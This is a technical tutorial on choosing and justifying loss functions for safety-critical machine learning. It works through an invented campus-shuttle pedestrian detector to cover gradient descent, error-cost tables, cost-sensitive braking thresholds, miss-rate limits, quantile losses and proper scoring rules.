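# Choosing and Justifying a Loss Function for Safety-Related Machine Learning

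## What a loss function does during training

A loss function is a formula that compares a machine-learning model's prediction with the correct answer and returns a single number, the loss, which is lower for better predictions. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average loss over a large collection of examples is as low as the procedure can get it, so the choice of formula determines which mistakes training reduces and which it leaves. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (2023) covers 43 of the most widely used loss functions. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, says that people usually choose by rule of thumb from a modest set of hand-made losses, which were designed for broad classes of task rather than the specific task at hand. Choosing by custom does little harm in a film recommender, but a component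 whose errors can injure people needs a better justification for its loss.

### The shuttle component

The running example is an invented pedestrian detector for an electric shuttle, and all its figures are illustrative. The shuttle carries passengers around a campus at up to 20 km/h, with a camera facing the road ahead. A neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic) processes each camera frame. It outputs the probability that a pedestrian is in the braking zone (the 15 metres of road directly in front of the shuttle) and the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian. Separate, conventionally programmed software uses both numbers to decide whether to brake. Because some passengers stand, the shuttle brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. Allowing half a second of delay, it needs about 10.5 metres to stop from full speed, which leaves 4.5 metres of the braking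 zone to spare.

The component can fail by missing a pedestrian or by reporting one who is not there, since a needless stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a similar system, SMIRK, which provides emergency braking on rural roads. Radar finds an object, and a camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers built and tested it only in a simulator, and they warn against putting it in a real vehicle. They too require it to resist false alarms, or "braking for ghosts", such as an emergency stop for a traffic cone.

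### One training step by hand

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written θ. It turns an input x (here, a camera frame) into a prediction ŷ. The training data are pairs of an input x and its correct answer y. For the shuttle, a person marks the pedestrians in each recorded frame, and a laser rangefinder supplies the true distance.

Real networks have millions of parameters, but one is enough to show the procedure. A pedestrian twice as far away looks half as tall in the image, so a crude model can estimate distance from the pedestrian's height in pixels alone. Let x be 100 divided by that height, and let the predicted distance in metres be ŷ = θx. With the shuttle's invented camera, an adult who appears 100 pixels tall (x = 1) is 17 metres away, and one who appears 50 pixels tall (x = 2) is 34 metres away. The right value of θ for adults is 17. Training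 starts from an arbitrary value, say θ = 10.

Those two adults can serve as a batch, a small sample of the training data. The model predicts 10 and 20 metres. With squared error, (ŷ − y)², as the loss, their losses are 49 and 196, which average 122.5.

The next step is to calculate how that average responds to a small change in θ. For each example, the slope is the product of two rates. The squared error changes with the prediction at a rate of 2(ŷ − y), which is −14 for the first example and −28 for the second. The prediction changes with θ at a rate of x, which is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The slopes are therefore −14 and −56, and their average is −35. Because this average is negative, a slight increase in θ would lower the loss.

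The update rule then moves θ against the slope:

θ_new = θ − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer sets. With η = 0.1, the new value of θ is 10 − 0.1 × (−35) = 13.5. The predictions become 13.5 and 27 metres, and the average loss falls from 122.5 to about 30.6. Each step on this batch halves the remaining gap to 17, so a second step takes θ to 15.25 and a third to about 16.1. With η = 0.4, the first step would take θ to 24, as far above 17 as it started below, and the second would return it to 10. With any larger η, every step would move θ further from 17.

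In a network, θ is a long list of parameters and the gradient is an equally long list of slopes. Backpropagation, which Raymond credits to a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues, computes these slopes. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers, multiplying slopes as above and reusing intermediate results, so that one backward pass gives the slope for every parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats the whole cycle on one small random batch after another, because estimating the gradient from a few examples takes far less computation than calculating it exactly from all of them. Adam, which Raymond describes as the most common optimiser in current work, uses the same gradients but adds running averages of past gradients and rescales the steps.

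The loss formula enters this calculation only through the factor 2(ŷ − y), which is the slope of the loss at the model's output. Training does not use the loss values 49 and 196 to update the parameters θ, so two losses with the same slopes everywhere would train the same model. The size of those slopes affects how training proceeds in ways that need separate treatment. Once training ends, engineers freeze the parameters and no longer use the loss, because on the road nobody supplies a correct answer to compare with the model's output.

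### Loss, training objective, metric, error cost and reward

The loss scores one prediction. The training objective is what the optimiser, the procedure that applies the update rule, actually minimises: the average loss over the training data plus any penalties that the engineer adds. A common penalty discourages large parameters, and the objective then reads

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + (λ/n) Σ θⱼ²

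where L is the loss, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. Raymond calls the average on its own a "cost function" and the whole expression an "objective function", and points out that two standard textbooks, by Bishop and by Goodfellow and colleagues, explicitly decline to separate any of these terms. Standards tend to blur them as well. In EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in March 2024, the phrase is "cost/loss function", and it has to do for both the loss and the training objective.

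The word "cost" can mislead here because it makes a safety engineer think of harm. The error cost is the harm that people assign to one kind of error, such as a missed pedestrian or a needless stop, before anyone chooses a loss. It comes from an analysis of accidents and injuries, but most losses do not. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, object that the usual losses are abstract distances between true and predicted values and do not measure outcomes such as loss of life. The 49 in the worked example is in square metres, so it does not measure injury.

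A metric is a measure that people use to judge the trained model, such as the share of pedestrians it missed. It doesn't need a useful slope, because training doesn't rely on it. The same formula can be both a loss and a metric, and writers often use the two words interchangeably. *Loss Functions in Deep Learning* (Elharrouss, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) introduces mean squared error and cross-entropy, two of the most common losses, as "fundamental metrics". Readers who see that a model "achieved a low error" should check whether the number is the training loss or a separate measurement on other data.

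Reinforcement learning uses a reward, a score that training pushes up instead of down as the system tries out actions. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, defines a reward as an end goal in the form of a function for which the system must find the best solution. The reward scores what the system did and doesn't require a correct answer for comparison. The shuttle component has correct answers for every frame and uses no reward.

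### From harm to a trained model

Before the shuttle carries anyone, its makers have to argue that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument divides one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a design record. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for machine-learning components, from the hazards of the whole system to deployment. The SMIRK developers followed it and produced 34 separate artefacts. Part of such an argument has to show that the learning process was fit to produce a model that meets its requirements, and the choice of loss belongs in that part.

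The justification for a loss function is hard to write because several steps separate the loss from the harm that prompted it. Developers translate the harm into an ML safety requirement (a testable limit on the component's behaviour), choose a metric to represent that requirement, and choose a loss to stand in for the metric. Training then uses the average loss over batches of data to produce a model. Any one of these steps can fail even if all the others succeed.

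Hawkins and colleagues take the example of a car approaching a crossing, whose detection component must identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres away. The detector marks people by drawing rectangles, called bounding boxes, around them. For the model, the requirement becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. A detector that misses a pedestrian entirely does not break this rule, because it draws no box. The guidance covers that case with a further requirement, which someone had to think to add, that the component identify the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down a "semantic gap", and they consider it very hard to formalise even a credible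 set of requirements for an open environment.

The 0.93 then needs a metric. Suppose pedestrians are in the shuttle's braking zone in 5% of frames and the testers measure accuracy over all frames. A component that always outputs "nobody there" is right in 95% of frames and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a model does not generally let anyone measure risk or safety directly, and that errors counted equally can have very different effects. Their example is a 40 mph sign that a model misreads as 30 or as 70.

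Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of missed pedestrians, because a tiny change in a parameter almost never changes the count, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere. Engineers therefore train on a smoother quantity such as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. However, a model with lower cross-entropy can miss more pedestrians. Suppose two frames each show a pedestrian in the braking zone, and the software reacts to any probability above 0.5. Model A outputs 0.60 for both frames, so its average cross-entropy is 0.51 and the software reacts to both pedestrians. Model B outputs 0.99 and 0.45, so its average cross-entropy is 0.40, which is better by the training objective, but the software misses the second pedestrian.

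The loss that matters is the expected loss over everything the shuttle will meet in service. Statisticians call this the risk, but safety engineers use that word differently. Nobody can compute the expected loss, so training uses the average loss over recorded examples instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why the two can differ. The recordings may come from conditions unlike those in service. Even if the conditions match, the recordings may contain nothing from some rare region, and the model's output there then depends on the form of the model, not on evidence. They add that a system in service meets a finite number of cases, so even a model with the lowest possible expected loss can do much worse than expected on the cases it meets.

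The "correct answers" are also a substitute, since they are usually somebody's judgement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled the labels by adjudication rather than by majority vote.

Even a sound loss on representative data does not determine a single model. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes sets of trained models that performed about equally well on data like their training data but behaved differently on other data. For example, on dry-weather recordings, one shuttle network might rely on the shape of a person's legs and another on the shadow at their feet. Both would have the same average loss, but they would behave differently under an overcast sky. The paper concludes that, without further assumptions, validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose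 among such models. Good performance on unfamiliar data is no guarantee either, because it can be accidental.

### What reaches the optimiser

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, describe training as optimising a model against an objective function that reflects the requirements. This is a fair statement of the aim, but the update rule does not enforce it. The rule uses only the training objective and the examples, so anything in the requirements document that neither of them captures has no effect on the parameters. Adelard treats the training data as the real specification of such a system, and expects inconsistencies between it and the requirements as the designers understand them. This view is right about the data but omits the loss, since training on the same examples with a different loss can produce a different model.

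Suppose the engineers train the one-parameter distance model on recordings that include no children. Training settles at θ = 17, and the average loss falls to zero. But children are shorter than adults, so a child who appears 100 pixels tall is only about 12 metres away, while an adult who appears that tall is 17 metres away. The model therefore estimates the child's distance as 17 metres, which is outside the braking zone. If the shuttle braked on distance alone, it would start braking when the child was 10.6 metres away instead of 15, and it needs 10.5 metres to stop.

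If we add one child for every nine adults, all 100 pixels tall for simplicity, the average squared error is lowest at θ = 16.5. Adults now appear half a metre too close, which does no harm, but the child at 12 metres appears to be at 16.5. The shuttle would begin to brake at 10.9 metres, with 40 centimetres to spare. The optimiser has again found the minimum. The requirements may well forbid overstating a distance by more than a metre, but squared error assigns the same loss to 4.5 metres too far and 4.5 metres too near, and the nine adults outweigh the child in the average.

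The engineers could record more children, or give the model an input that helps distinguish children from adults. They could also change the loss to penalize an overestimate more than an underestimate of the same size. They would then have to decide how much more, which is a question about injuries that they cannot answer from the training data.

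## Deciding what each error costs

Overstating a distance is worse than understating it, by an amount that depends on what the shuttle does next and who gets hurt. Engineers learn this from a hazard analysis, a study of the ways the whole system can injure people. They should finish it before anyone proposes a loss function, because otherwise people may be tempted to pick costs that suit a convenient formula. The analysis should end in a table that assigns a cost to each kind of error.

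### From hazards to a table

The two accidents that matter most are the shuttle hitting a pedestrian and a standing passenger falling when it brakes. The analysts work back from each accident to the component errors that could cause it. For each error, they multiply their estimates of how likely it is to hurt someone and how severe the injury would typically be. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, likewise defines risk as the expected cost of harm, and counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold. The analysts therefore leave a delay of a few seconds out of the table.

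The figures below are illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary. The shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h, and the two distance rows assume that it uses only distance to decide when to brake.

| Error | What the shuttle does | Chance of injury | Typical harm | Error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in the braking zone | Drives on | 1 in 5 | 500 | 100 |
| Reports a pedestrian in an empty zone | Stops needlessly | 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 |
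| Overstates a distance by 6 m | Brakes at 9 m instead of 15 m | 1 in 5 | 150 | 30 |
| Understates a distance by 6 m | Stops for someone 18 m away | 1 in 50 | 50 | 1 |

The 1 in 5 allows for pedestrians who step aside and for later frames in which the model detects the person, so an "error" here is a wrong braking decision, not a single bad frame. In the third row, the shuttle needs 10.5 metres to stop but has only 9, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 9 km/h. With an overestimate of 4 metres, it would still stop in time. The injury cost therefore stays at zero until the overestimate is too large for the shuttle to stop in time, then climbs, which makes it very different from the square of the error.

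### The threshold that minimises expected cost

The first two rows are enough to decide when to brake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from a simple principle: choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possible truth. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian is in the zone, and let correct decisions cost nothing for now. Driving on has an expected cost of 100p, and braking has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Braking is cheaper when

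1 − p < 100p, that is, when p > 1/101 ≈ 0.0099

At a probability of 0.05, braking has an expected cost of 0.95 and driving on has one of 5, so the shuttle should brake even though the zone is probably empty. Many classifiers default to a threshold of 0.5, which would make the shuttle drive on. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, says this default is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

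If correct decisions have costs too, the table has four cells. Write B for the cost of braking and D for the cost of driving on, with a subscript of 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. Elkan's threshold is then

p* = (B₀ − D₀) / (B₀ − D₀ + D₁ − B₁)

Multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves p* unchanged. The analysts therefore only need to judge how many needless stops are as bad as one miss, and do not need to value a life in euros.

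Elkan requires that a wrong decision always cost more than the right one. If an analyst assigns a needless stop zero cost, p* falls to zero and the best policy is never to move. He also warns against measuring the entries in a cost table from different baselines. In his example, a table published with a German credit data set, rejecting a good customer costs 1 and rejecting a bad one costs 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The shuttle calculation above has a similar error. A justified stop can throw a passenger to the floor just as a needless one can, so B₁ should be 1 rather than 0. Correcting this moves the threshold from 1/101 to 1/100, which is negligible here but would matter more if a miss were only a few times as bad as a stop.

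### Putting harm into the loss

Once we have a table of costs, it seems natural to train on it. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car engineers, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) object that the usual losses do not distinguish errors by their effect on safety. They also use the example of pedestrian detection, where a miss is "catastrophic" but a false detection is only "major", since it could cause an unnecessary abrupt stop.

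Delseny and colleagues draw on Varshney, who points out that the harm an error does to people may depend on the input x as well as on the prediction ŷ and the true value y, so the loss function becomes L(x, ŷ, y). For example, if the shuttle is travelling at full speed and its model misses a pedestrian 14 metres away, the model has about 0.6 seconds to correct the error in a later frame. If the pedestrian is 11 metres away, it has less than 0.1 seconds. Delseny and colleagues propose building such a measure of harm into the loss, and they call a model safe if it minimises the expected harm.

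That goes further than Varshney does. He defines safety as reducing both risk and uncertainty, where uncertainty means the probabilities are unknown. Minimising expected harm addresses only the risk. If the shuttle meets something unlike any of its recordings, little evidence supports the p in the braking rule, and a carefully chosen threshold doesn't help. For rare combinations of features, Varshney would always hand the case to a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh also accept constraints, or safeguards outside the learning algorithm, as ways to reduce uncertainty.

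Delseny and colleagues raise a different problem. Their definition of risk does not match the one in the aviation standard ARP4754A, which combines the severity of an event with its frequency. Including frequency can cause an error when someone copies a risk rating from a safety analysis into an error-cost table. The rating already reflects how rarely pedestrians step into the road, and so does the model's probability, so the braking rule would count their rarity twice. Their white paper leaves the design of a suitable loss as an open challenge.

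Later work has mostly used proxies for harm. For 3D object detectors, *USC* (2022) combines an ordinary accuracy loss with a safety term that rewards predicted boxes for covering the real object. The safety term is not enough by itself because an oversized box would also cover the object.

*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a loss that depends on the situation. It gives each pedestrian a criticality score between 0 and 1, based on distance and how soon a collision could happen. Pedestrians with higher scores have more influence on training. The share of critical pedestrians detected, meaning those within 20 metres and 1.7 seconds of a possible collision, rose from 88.1% to 90.6% with one detector and from 91.8% to 95.0% with another. But the validation data contained only 159 such pedestrians, so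 the gains amount to about four more pedestrians detected with the first and five with the second. The score also doesn't account for how severe an injury would be, and the paper leaves the harm of false alarms to future work.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, build safety into the metric instead. They study networks that assign a class to every pixel. They argue that five wrong pixels matter more when clustered on the vehicle's planned path than when scattered elsewhere, so their method scans the image for dense clusters of errors. This works better as a test than as a loss, because a pass or fail on density gives no useful gradient for training.

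### Costs in the decision rule or in training

The shuttle's makers can train the network without regard to costs and then set the braking threshold to 1/101, or they can include the costs in training. Elkan proved that the two methods can, in principle, produce the same decisions. If a learning algorithm uses a threshold of 0.5, multiplying the weight of every empty frame by p*/(1 − p*), where p* is the desired threshold, makes it decide as though its threshold were p*. For a threshold of 1/101, the multiplier is 1/100.

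The outputs differ, however. Where the true probability is 0.05, an ideal model trained on the reweighted frames outputs 0.84. Any other software that treats this number as a probability will greatly overestimate the true one. If engineers reweight the frames and also apply the 1/101 threshold, they count the costs twice, and the shuttle brakes whenever the true probability exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

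Elkan recommends training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. The makers can then change the cost ratio without retraining, such as when every passenger on a route sits, and a reviewer can check the threshold by hand. scikit-learn has a tool that searches for the threshold with the lowest stated cost.

The same approach works with more than two actions. In *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Kamale and colleagues (2023) drew up a table of costs, in thousands of euros, for mistaking each of ten traffic signs for another. They based the costs on estimates for traffic violations, such as fines and vehicle damage. These are easy to look up but poor measures of injury. The researchers applied the costs to a trained network's output and chose the sign with the lowest conditional value-at-risk, which is the average cost over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen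 fraction of the total.

This measure is much more cautious than an ordinary average. Suppose the shuttle's makers average only the worst 5% of outcomes. At p = 0.005, misses make up a tenth of that 5%, so driving on scores 10, while braking scores 1. The shuttle would brake at any probability above 0.0005, about a twentieth of the earlier threshold. Anyone who combines such a measure with a high cost for misses should know that both make the system more cautious.

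One reason to include error costs in training is that even a perfectly placed threshold cannot correct poor probability estimates. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, argues that a model trained on very unbalanced data may use almost none of its capacity for the rare class, which would make its estimates for that class poor. Elkan's contrary advice is based on an analysis of Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, so it does not settle the question for deep networks. Training can also use information that is unavailable on the road, such as the measured distance and speed of each pedestrian in a recording.

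For the shuttle, it makes sense to start with the decision rule. If tests show that the probabilities near 0.01 are unreliable, the makers can add severity weights, which make dangerous errors count more in training, and then recompute the threshold.

### Objections to the figures

Many people will object that a broken hip and a death do not belong on one scale. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) makes a milder version of this point about medical screening, where harms such as anxiety and pain are hard to value precisely. Another question is whose harm counts, since the pedestrian, the passenger and the shuttle's operator are different parties.

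The reply is that the shuttle has to brake at some probability, and any threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless stop. A threshold of 0.5 implies that they are equally bad. If the table is left blank, someone still sets this ratio by choosing the threshold, but readers can't see who did. This reply doesn't show that 100 is the right ratio, or that the analysts are entitled to choose it for everyone else.

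The figures are also guesses. The 100 in the table is the product of two estimates, each of which could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The makers can at least find out which decisions depend on the figures.

| Cost of a miss, if a needless stop costs 1 | Brake above | At p = 0.05 | At p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0909 | Drive on | Drive on |
| 100 | 0.0099 | Brake | Drive on |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | Brake | Brake |

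At a probability of 0.05, any ratio above 19 leads to braking, so it makes no difference whether the right ratio is 50 or 500. For ratios from 10 to 1,000, the choice of ratio affects the decision only when the probability is between about 0.001 and 0.091. The makers can count the recorded frames in that range and look at them.

Guessing the ratio too low is worse than guessing it too high, at least for a single decision. If the true ratio is 100 and the makers use 10, the expected cost of a decision rises by at most about 8.2. If they use 1,000, it rises by at most 0.9. But a shuttle on a quiet campus encounters far more frames where the probability of a pedestrian is tiny than frames where it is moderate, so the needless stops caused by too high a ratio could add more to the total cost. A threshold of 0.001 also requires the network's very small probabilities to be accurate. Among 10,000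 frames given that probability, about 10 should contain a pedestrian, so testing the network's calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) takes a great deal of data.

### A price or a limit

Safety requirements often limit how frequently one error may occur instead of weighting it against other errors. For example, a rule that the component may miss no more than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 doesn't specify how many needless stops are as bad as one miss. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) treats working to such a limit as a separate aim, the Neyman–Pearson paradigm, which minimises one kind of error while keeping the other below a set level. Huang describes the same practice in medicine, where developers fix the share of sick patients that a test must detect and then minimise false alarms.

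Costs and limits are closely related. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses costs to meet limits. Raising the cost of a miss lowers the threshold, which reduces misses, so the shuttle's makers can raise the cost until the component meets the limit. However, a cost allows one more miss if it avoids enough stops, while a limit rules out that trade once misses reach the set level.

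Setting a limit on the miss rate needs care because safety engineers usually work in failures per hour, while a miss rate is a share of pedestrians. Converting between them depends on how often the car meets an obstacle. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a car that makes one error per 1,000 obstacles fails 0.06 times an hour in the city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour.

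A limit also needs to be checked on data that was not used for training. Huang simulated linear classifiers tuned to detect exactly 95% of the prioritised class in their training data, and on new data they detected less than 95% on average. The fitting procedure picks the classifier that performs best on one sample, and part of that performance is luck. Huang's correction adjusts the threshold, either to hit the limit on average or to meet it with high probability. The shuttle's network is not linear, but its makers would also overestimate its detection rate if they set the threshold on the training frames. Constrained training, which builds the limit into the optimisation, does not remove the need for this check.

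If the hazard analysis or a regulator sets a limit on misses, the shuttle has to meet it whatever the table implies. The analysts can then use the table to choose among the thresholds that meet the limit. Suppose tests on fresh recordings show that the limit requires a threshold of 0.004 or lower. The table alone would have allowed 0.0099, so the limit is the stricter requirement, and a threshold of 0.004 means treating a miss as 249 times as bad as a needless stop. If the analysts find that ratio absurd, they should re-examine both the limit and the table before anyone trains a model.

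## Matching the loss to the output

The shuttle's braking threshold of 1/101 makes sense only if the software compares it with a probability. The loss determines what the model learns to output, so an output labelled a probability may not be one.

The choice of loss matters because the input rarely settles the answer. Two frames can look the same to the network although the pedestrians in them stand at different distances, and the network has to output one number for both. A loss's target quantity is the feature of the outcome distribution, such as its mean or median, that gives the lowest expected loss when the model outputs it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name a target quantity and use a loss that fits it. A loss L fits the target quantity T if, for every distribution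 of outcomes y and every prediction ŷ,

E[L(y, T)] ≤ E[L(y, ŷ)]

where E is the average over the possible outcomes.

Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price to show what happens when the loss used for scoring doesn't match the forecast. One forecaster, the expert, knew the process and always gave the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Of these three, the expert had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. But the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting divided the absolute error by the forecast. A fourth forecaster, who adapted his forecast to each loss, matched or beat the other three on all of them. A team that trains one distance network on squared error and another on absolute error, then compares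 them on absolute error alone, risks the same mismatch.

### Mean, median and quantile

Elharrouss and colleagues list squared error and absolute error as popular losses for continuous data, but the two have different target quantities. If the outcome y has mean m, the expected squared error of a prediction ŷ is

E[(ŷ − y)²] = (ŷ − m)² + E[(y − m)²]

The prediction has no effect on the last term, so the minimum is at ŷ = m, the mean.

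With absolute error, |ŷ − y|, raising ŷ by a tiny amount h increases the loss by h for every outcome below ŷ and reduces it by h for every outcome above. Raising ŷ therefore lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above ŷ, and the expected loss is smallest at the median.

The pinball loss charges different rates for the two directions. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1,

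L(y, ŷ) = (1 − α)(ŷ − y) if ŷ ≥ y, and α(y − ŷ) if ŷ < y

Raising ŷ by h now adds (1 − α)h for outcomes at or below ŷ and saves αh for outcomes above it. The slope of the expected loss is

(1 − α) P(y ≤ ŷ) − α (1 − P(y ≤ ŷ)) = P(y ≤ ŷ) − α

The slope is zero at the α-quantile, where P(y ≤ ŷ) = α. If each metre of overestimate is r times as bad as each metre of underestimate, then (1 − α)/α = r, so α = 1/(1 + r).

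### The shuttle's distance output

Suppose a frame shows a figure half hidden by a hedge. In recorded frames that look like this one, the true distance was 10, 12, 14, 16 or 48 metres, equally often. An ideal model would output a different distance for each loss. If the shuttle went by distance alone, it would brake for anything under 15 metres.

| Loss | Output | Does the shuttle brake? |
|---|---|---|
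| Squared error | 20 m | No |
| Absolute error ÷ predicted distance | 16 m | No |
| Huber loss, switching at 5 m | 14.25 m | Yes |
| Absolute error | 14 m | Yes |
| Squared error, overestimates weighted nine times | 13.1 m | Yes |
| Absolute error ÷ true distance | 12 m | Yes |
| Pinball loss, α = 0.1 | 10 m | Yes |

Minimising squared error predicts the mean, 20 metres, which is farther than the distance in four of the five cases. The one distant case pulls the mean out of the braking zone, although the pedestrian is inside the zone in three of the cases.

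If overestimates are nine times as bad per metre as underestimates, α is 0.1 and the right output is 10 metres. If each metre of underestimate adds 1 to the loss, the expected loss is 10 for an output of 10 metres, 18 for the median and 56 for the mean. The pinball loss adds the same penalty for each extra metre of overestimate, so it can't reproduce the sudden rise in harm once an overestimate is too large for the shuttle to stop in time. The exact ratio hardly matters in this example, because any ratio above 4 leads to 10 metres. When distances vary smoothly, though, a 0.1 quantile still overstates the distance in about one case in ten.

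If engineers keep squared error but multiply it by nine for overestimates, the target quantity becomes an expectile, a relative of the mean that still depends on how far away the distant cases are. If the farthest pedestrian stood at 100 metres instead of 48, the expectile would rise from 13.1 to 15.2 metres and the shuttle would not brake, while the quantile would stay at 10. The Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones, also has its own target quantity, so engineers who adopt it to reduce the effect of outliers change what the model estimates. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) treats the losses for quantiles and expectiles as limiting cases of the generalized Huber loss.

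Dividing the loss by the true distance has a similar effect. Gneiting proved that if each example's loss is weighted according to its true outcome, the target is still the same quantity, such as the median, but of the reweighted distribution. Dividing the absolute error by the true distance gives near pedestrians more weight, which moves the median from 14 to 12 metres. Severity weights based on the true distance will shift the output in the same way, so a reviewer should ask what a model trained with the weighted loss estimates.

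For some quantities, no loss exists that would train a single output to equal them. Gneiting proved this for conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. Liu and colleagues used conditional value-at-risk to choose traffic signs, but avoided the problem by calculating it from the network's class probabilities.

### Yes/no outputs

Most safety components output something other than a distance, and the table below lists the usual loss for each type of output. A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns one logit z into a number between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns several logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Bounding boxes and pixel masks raise separate training problems.

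| Output | Output layer | Loss | Target quantity | Usual mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | One sigmoid | Cross-entropy | Probability of yes | Absolute error |
| One of several classes | Softmax | Cross-entropy | Probability of each class | Squared error on class numbers |
| Several labels at once | One sigmoid per label | Sum of yes/no cross-entropies | Probability of each label | Softmax |
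| Ordered grades | Softmax, added up from the top grade | Cross-entropy at each grade boundary | Probability of reaching each grade | Squared error on grade numbers |
| Count | Exponential | Poisson loss | Mean count | Treating the mean as the chance of at least one |
| Time to an event | One sigmoid per time interval | Cross-entropy over the intervals observed | Distribution of times | Dropping unfinished cases |
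| Single measured value | Plain number | Squared, absolute or pinball | Mean, median or quantile | Squared error when one direction is worse |
| Value with its own uncertainty | Plain number and a positive spread | Gaussian log loss | Mean and variance | Penalising the stated spread |

If a model outputs a probability, its loss should be proper. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other output achieves that minimum. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the idea's development in the 1970s to meteorology, economics and psychology. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory.

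Cross-entropy is strictly proper for a yes/no output, and the proof is short. Let p be the true probability of a pedestrian and q the model's output. The loss is −log q if someone is there and −log(1 − q) if not, so its expected value is

C(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and its slope is

C′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so C has a single minimum, at q = p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, the same slope drives q all the way to that end. The excess loss from any other output is

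C(q) − C(p) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. When the true probability is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.199 for an output of 0.05, 0.240 for 0.01 and 0.292 for 0.20.

Absolute error fails this test. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q, which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half. A network that minimised it would output 0 for a frame with a 40% chance of a pedestrian, and changing the braking threshold could not fix that. The linear score, which is the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, has the same flaw. Gneiting and Raftery show that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Counting wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper, because outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same loss. Focal loss,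 a popular variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples, is not proper.

The Brier score, which is the squared error between q and the correct answer (0 or 1), is strictly proper, so the makers could use it instead of cross-entropy. Schervish showed, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that under mild conditions any proper loss for a yes/no output is a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong decisions over all possible thresholds t. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while cross-entropy uses a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. The shuttle decides near 0.01, so cross-entropy is the better choice. However, cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a mislabelled frame can produce an enormous loss.

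### Classes, labels and grades

Suppose the makers add an output that identifies the nearest obstacle, with 1 for a pedestrian, 2 for a parked car and 3 for a cyclist. If the obstacle is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, squared error on these numbers leads to an output of 2. The shuttle would then treat the obstacle as a parked car, although it certainly isn't one. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so a different numbering would give a different answer.

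The usual remedy is one logit per class, with the softmax

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

and the loss −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss is strictly proper, and its target quantity is the whole set of class probabilities. Language models use the same pairing to predict the next piece of text.

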